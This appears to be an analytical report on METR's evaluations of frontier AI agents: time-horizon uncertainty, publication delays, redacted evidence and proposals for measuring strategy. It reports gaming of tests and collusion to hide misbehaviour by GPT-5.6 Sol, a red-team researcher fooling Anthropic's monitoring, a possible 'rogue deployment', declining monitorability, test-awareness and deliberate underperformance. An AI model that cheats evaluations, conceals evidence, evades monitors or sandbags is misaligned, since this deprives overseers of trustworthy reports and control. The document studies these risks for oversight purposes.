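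The full interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than three times as wide as the interval for Opus 4.5. Proportionally it is only slightly wider, with the top about 12 times the bottom instead of 11. A working year is also 12 times as long as a working month, so if METR measured a future agent with the same proportional uncertainty, it could not tell a one-month horizon from a one-year horizon. At the current growth rate, horizons would take 13 months to grow from one month to one year.

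These intervals also treat the human times as exact. Including the uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by another 14%, according to ErnestScribbler. METR can estimate the trend more precisely than any single horizon because some errors average out over many models. But a warning about a sudden gain would have to come from one or two new models.

### The cost of longer tasks

METR could add tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours, but it would have to time people doing them. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of one attempt at a 160-hour task at $8,000 or more. METR has typically collected about four attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian, which would bring the cost to $32,000 per task, or $640,000 for 20 tasks. Some of that money would go to attempts that yield no usable data, since nearly half the attempts on METR's earlier long tasks failed.

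AI companies could easily afford this, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Lee expects METR would struggle to recruit experienced programmers for work lasting several weeks, because many would have to leave their jobs. Timing someone on a task also takes as long as the task itself. One attempt at a 2,000-hour task would cost $100,000 and take a year, and at the current rate the best agents' horizons would grow tenfold in that time.

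In its November update, METR avoided much of this work by estimating most of the human times, which made the task lengths less certain. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of each task's human time against its difficulty for AI models whenever a suite gains longer tasks. If tasks rated at 100 hours turned out to be no harder for agents than tasks rated at 40, the plot would show it, and readers would know to distrust a jump from 40 to 100 hours.

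Longer tasks may also change what a time horizon measures. Cotra notes that several people can hardly share a one-hour debugging job, but a team can and usually should divide a project that takes years. She suspects that most big software projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If that were entirely true, agents that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on software projects of any size, and METR would measure few horizons between two weeks and several years.

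Cotra thinks this is probably not entirely true, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody working on it needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed rating tasks by how long a large team would need. A software port that takes one person two years but a large team one month would then count as a one-month task. This would separate projects that are merely big from those whose parts depend on one another, and that dependence is closer to what makes planning hard. But timing whole teams would cost even more than timing individuals.

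### When the agent cheats

An evaluator can have enough long tasks and still not get a usable estimate of a model's task horizon. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. At the November rate, growth from the lowest estimate to the highest would take more than 16 months.

Counting cheating as failure and counting it as success both rest on doubtful assumptions. The first assumes that Sol could not have done the task honestly, when it may have been able to but taken a shortcut instead. The second assumes that finding a hole in the test takes the same ability as doing the task. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the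 resulting interval runs from under two working days to almost six working years. METR notes that the wording of its tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have found a different rate.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had been monitoring the model's use inside the company and shared the incidents it found, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. A gradual arrival of strategic planning is supposed to help in this way, because models that are still clumsy at deception get caught.

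In some of the same incidents, Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to escape detection. From the outside, a model whose developers have fixed its misbehaviour looks the same as one that has become better at hiding it. METR says that evaluators cannot distinguish the two in a traditional evaluation before release, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

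### From internal use to publication

METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its full suite on a model. The runs should take about a day, but the software managing them breaks, tasks need repairs, and people must check any run that looks like cheating. METR publishes a model's horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate, and it warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described a chart that still ended with Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had added in May. At the November growth rate, horizons would have increased about 2.6-fold in those five months.

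Some results arrive within weeks, but others take months. METR posted a horizon for Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, the same month the model was released. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and published them in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers models that Anthropic had in July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

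| What METR published | Date of the model or test | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of Gemini 3 Pro | In public use by late November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | over 2 months |
| Observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 | 23 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 47 days |
| Judgement that Anthropic's models may have crossed an early warning threshold | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 113 days |

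The longest of these delays is about one doubling time. A similar delay in evidence of strategic ability would take up more than a quarter of the 13 months between one-month and one-year horizons. A company can act sooner than the public because it can test its own models as soon as it has them. But outsiders have to trust that it is running the right tests and will respond to bad results.

Evaluators who get access before release often have little time. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days. It also had ten business days to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1, and for that evaluation it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Ten days is enough for software tasks, which agents finish much faster than people, and probably for a simulated year of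 business, but it is far too short to find out whether a price rise has driven away real customers.

### What the companies withhold

METR's October assessment at Anthropic was much more thorough. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

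Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, since an account of what sped up Anthropic's research might help rivals speed up theirs. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

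Readers can still see the main estimate, but they have trouble judging how far to trust it. METR calculated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR says the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Readers who have not seen the redacted evidence cannot tell whether it supports either explanation. Publishing all of it might not have settled the question, because METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

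Sometimes the public version of a finding is also more definite than the private one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public wording mattered because it left out Anthropic's doubt about whether the true factor was above two.

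Earlier assessments also drew on evidence that the public could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February report, used a private supplement and five passages missing from the public version. Claude Mythos Preview later improved on its predecessors unusually fast, and Anthropic attributed the gains to human research rather than help from AI. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that jump, quotes the company's admission that its most direct evidence for this was also what it could "least" substantiate in public. If strategic ability jumped in the same way, outsiders might be unable to tell whether the jump was a one-off or the start of faster growth.

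### What outside evaluators can now see

Outsiders nevertheless see much more than they did in 2025. OpenAI has published how often its agents complete tasks its researchers give them. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For a May 2026 report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as private information about how the companies used them.

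METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises that work, makes the most direct public statement so far about strategic planning. It says that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or modelling an adversary. METR based this partly on eight open-ended challenges, including breaking into its own infrastructure. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

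No time horizon would have revealed this difference between software skill and strategy. The finding also concerned models used internally, and METR now considers regular assessments of whole companies more promising than testing each model at release. METR's terms with the companies have also improved. For the Sol evaluation in June, OpenAI had to approve METR's text and could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. By November, METR could state its main conclusions about Anthropic freely, although Anthropic could still edit METR's summaries of tests on individual models.

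Evaluators have also relied on reading what models write while they reason. During the same work, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

Visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable source of warning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without it. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that some properties that make agents possible to monitor were declining faster than AISI had expected. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that take a strong competition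 student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes at most for earlier models. A plan lasting months would probably still need notes, but an agent that can do this much reasoning unseen could leave the incriminating parts out of them.

### What would a direct measure of strategy need?

A direct test would give an agent a long project, let it choose what to attempt, and reveal the results of its choices late. Business simulations already do this, and they can fit a simulated year into days. Their main weakness is that each may reward a single insight, as CEO-Bench seems to reward improvements aimed at one group of customers. Evaluators could vary the rules between runs, so that rivals can copy such improvements easily in one economy but not in another. An agent that does well in both has probably worked out which economy it is in. The rivals should also plan and learn, since a strategy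 that beats a fixed formula may fail against a competitor that notices it.

To compare the models with human strategists, people would have to play the same simulations. Nobody knows whether a good manager would beat CEO-Bench's fixed rule, so it is hard to say whether the models that lost to it are poor strategists by human standards. Testing people this way would be much cheaper than timing them on long software tasks. If a player spent half an hour on each simulated week, the 500 days would take about 36 hours and cost $1,800 at METR's minimum rate. Twenty players would cost $36,000, slightly more than four attempts at a single 160-hour task.

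Three runs per model are too few. If an agent makes a profit in 5 runs out of 10, its true success rate could be from about 24% to 76%. With 50 profitable runs out of 100, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%. Evaluators would also learn more by reporting every run instead of the best one, and by scoring separate skills, such as how accurately the agent forecasts its cash or how quickly it drops a failing product. Those scores could improve well before the final results do.

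Some of the projects should be real, because a simulator's designers can include only the difficulties they have thought of. A one-year trial of a real business would end long after newer models had replaced the one being tested, but it would still help check the simulators. If the models that do best in a simulated year also do best in a real one, evaluators can put more trust in the simulated scores of newer models. Evaluators could start a new trial every few months to get results regularly.

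Finally, evaluators would have to test the strongest models inside the companies, around the time staff begin to use them, and with access to whatever reasoning the models still write down. An agent that recognises a test can behave differently in it, as Claude Fable 5.2 may have done when it realised that its vending machine was simulated. An agent with a hidden aim would have a reason to lose money on purpose. Evaluators could look for this by comparing its test results with its record on the company's own long projects, where doing badly would lose it the trust and access it needs.
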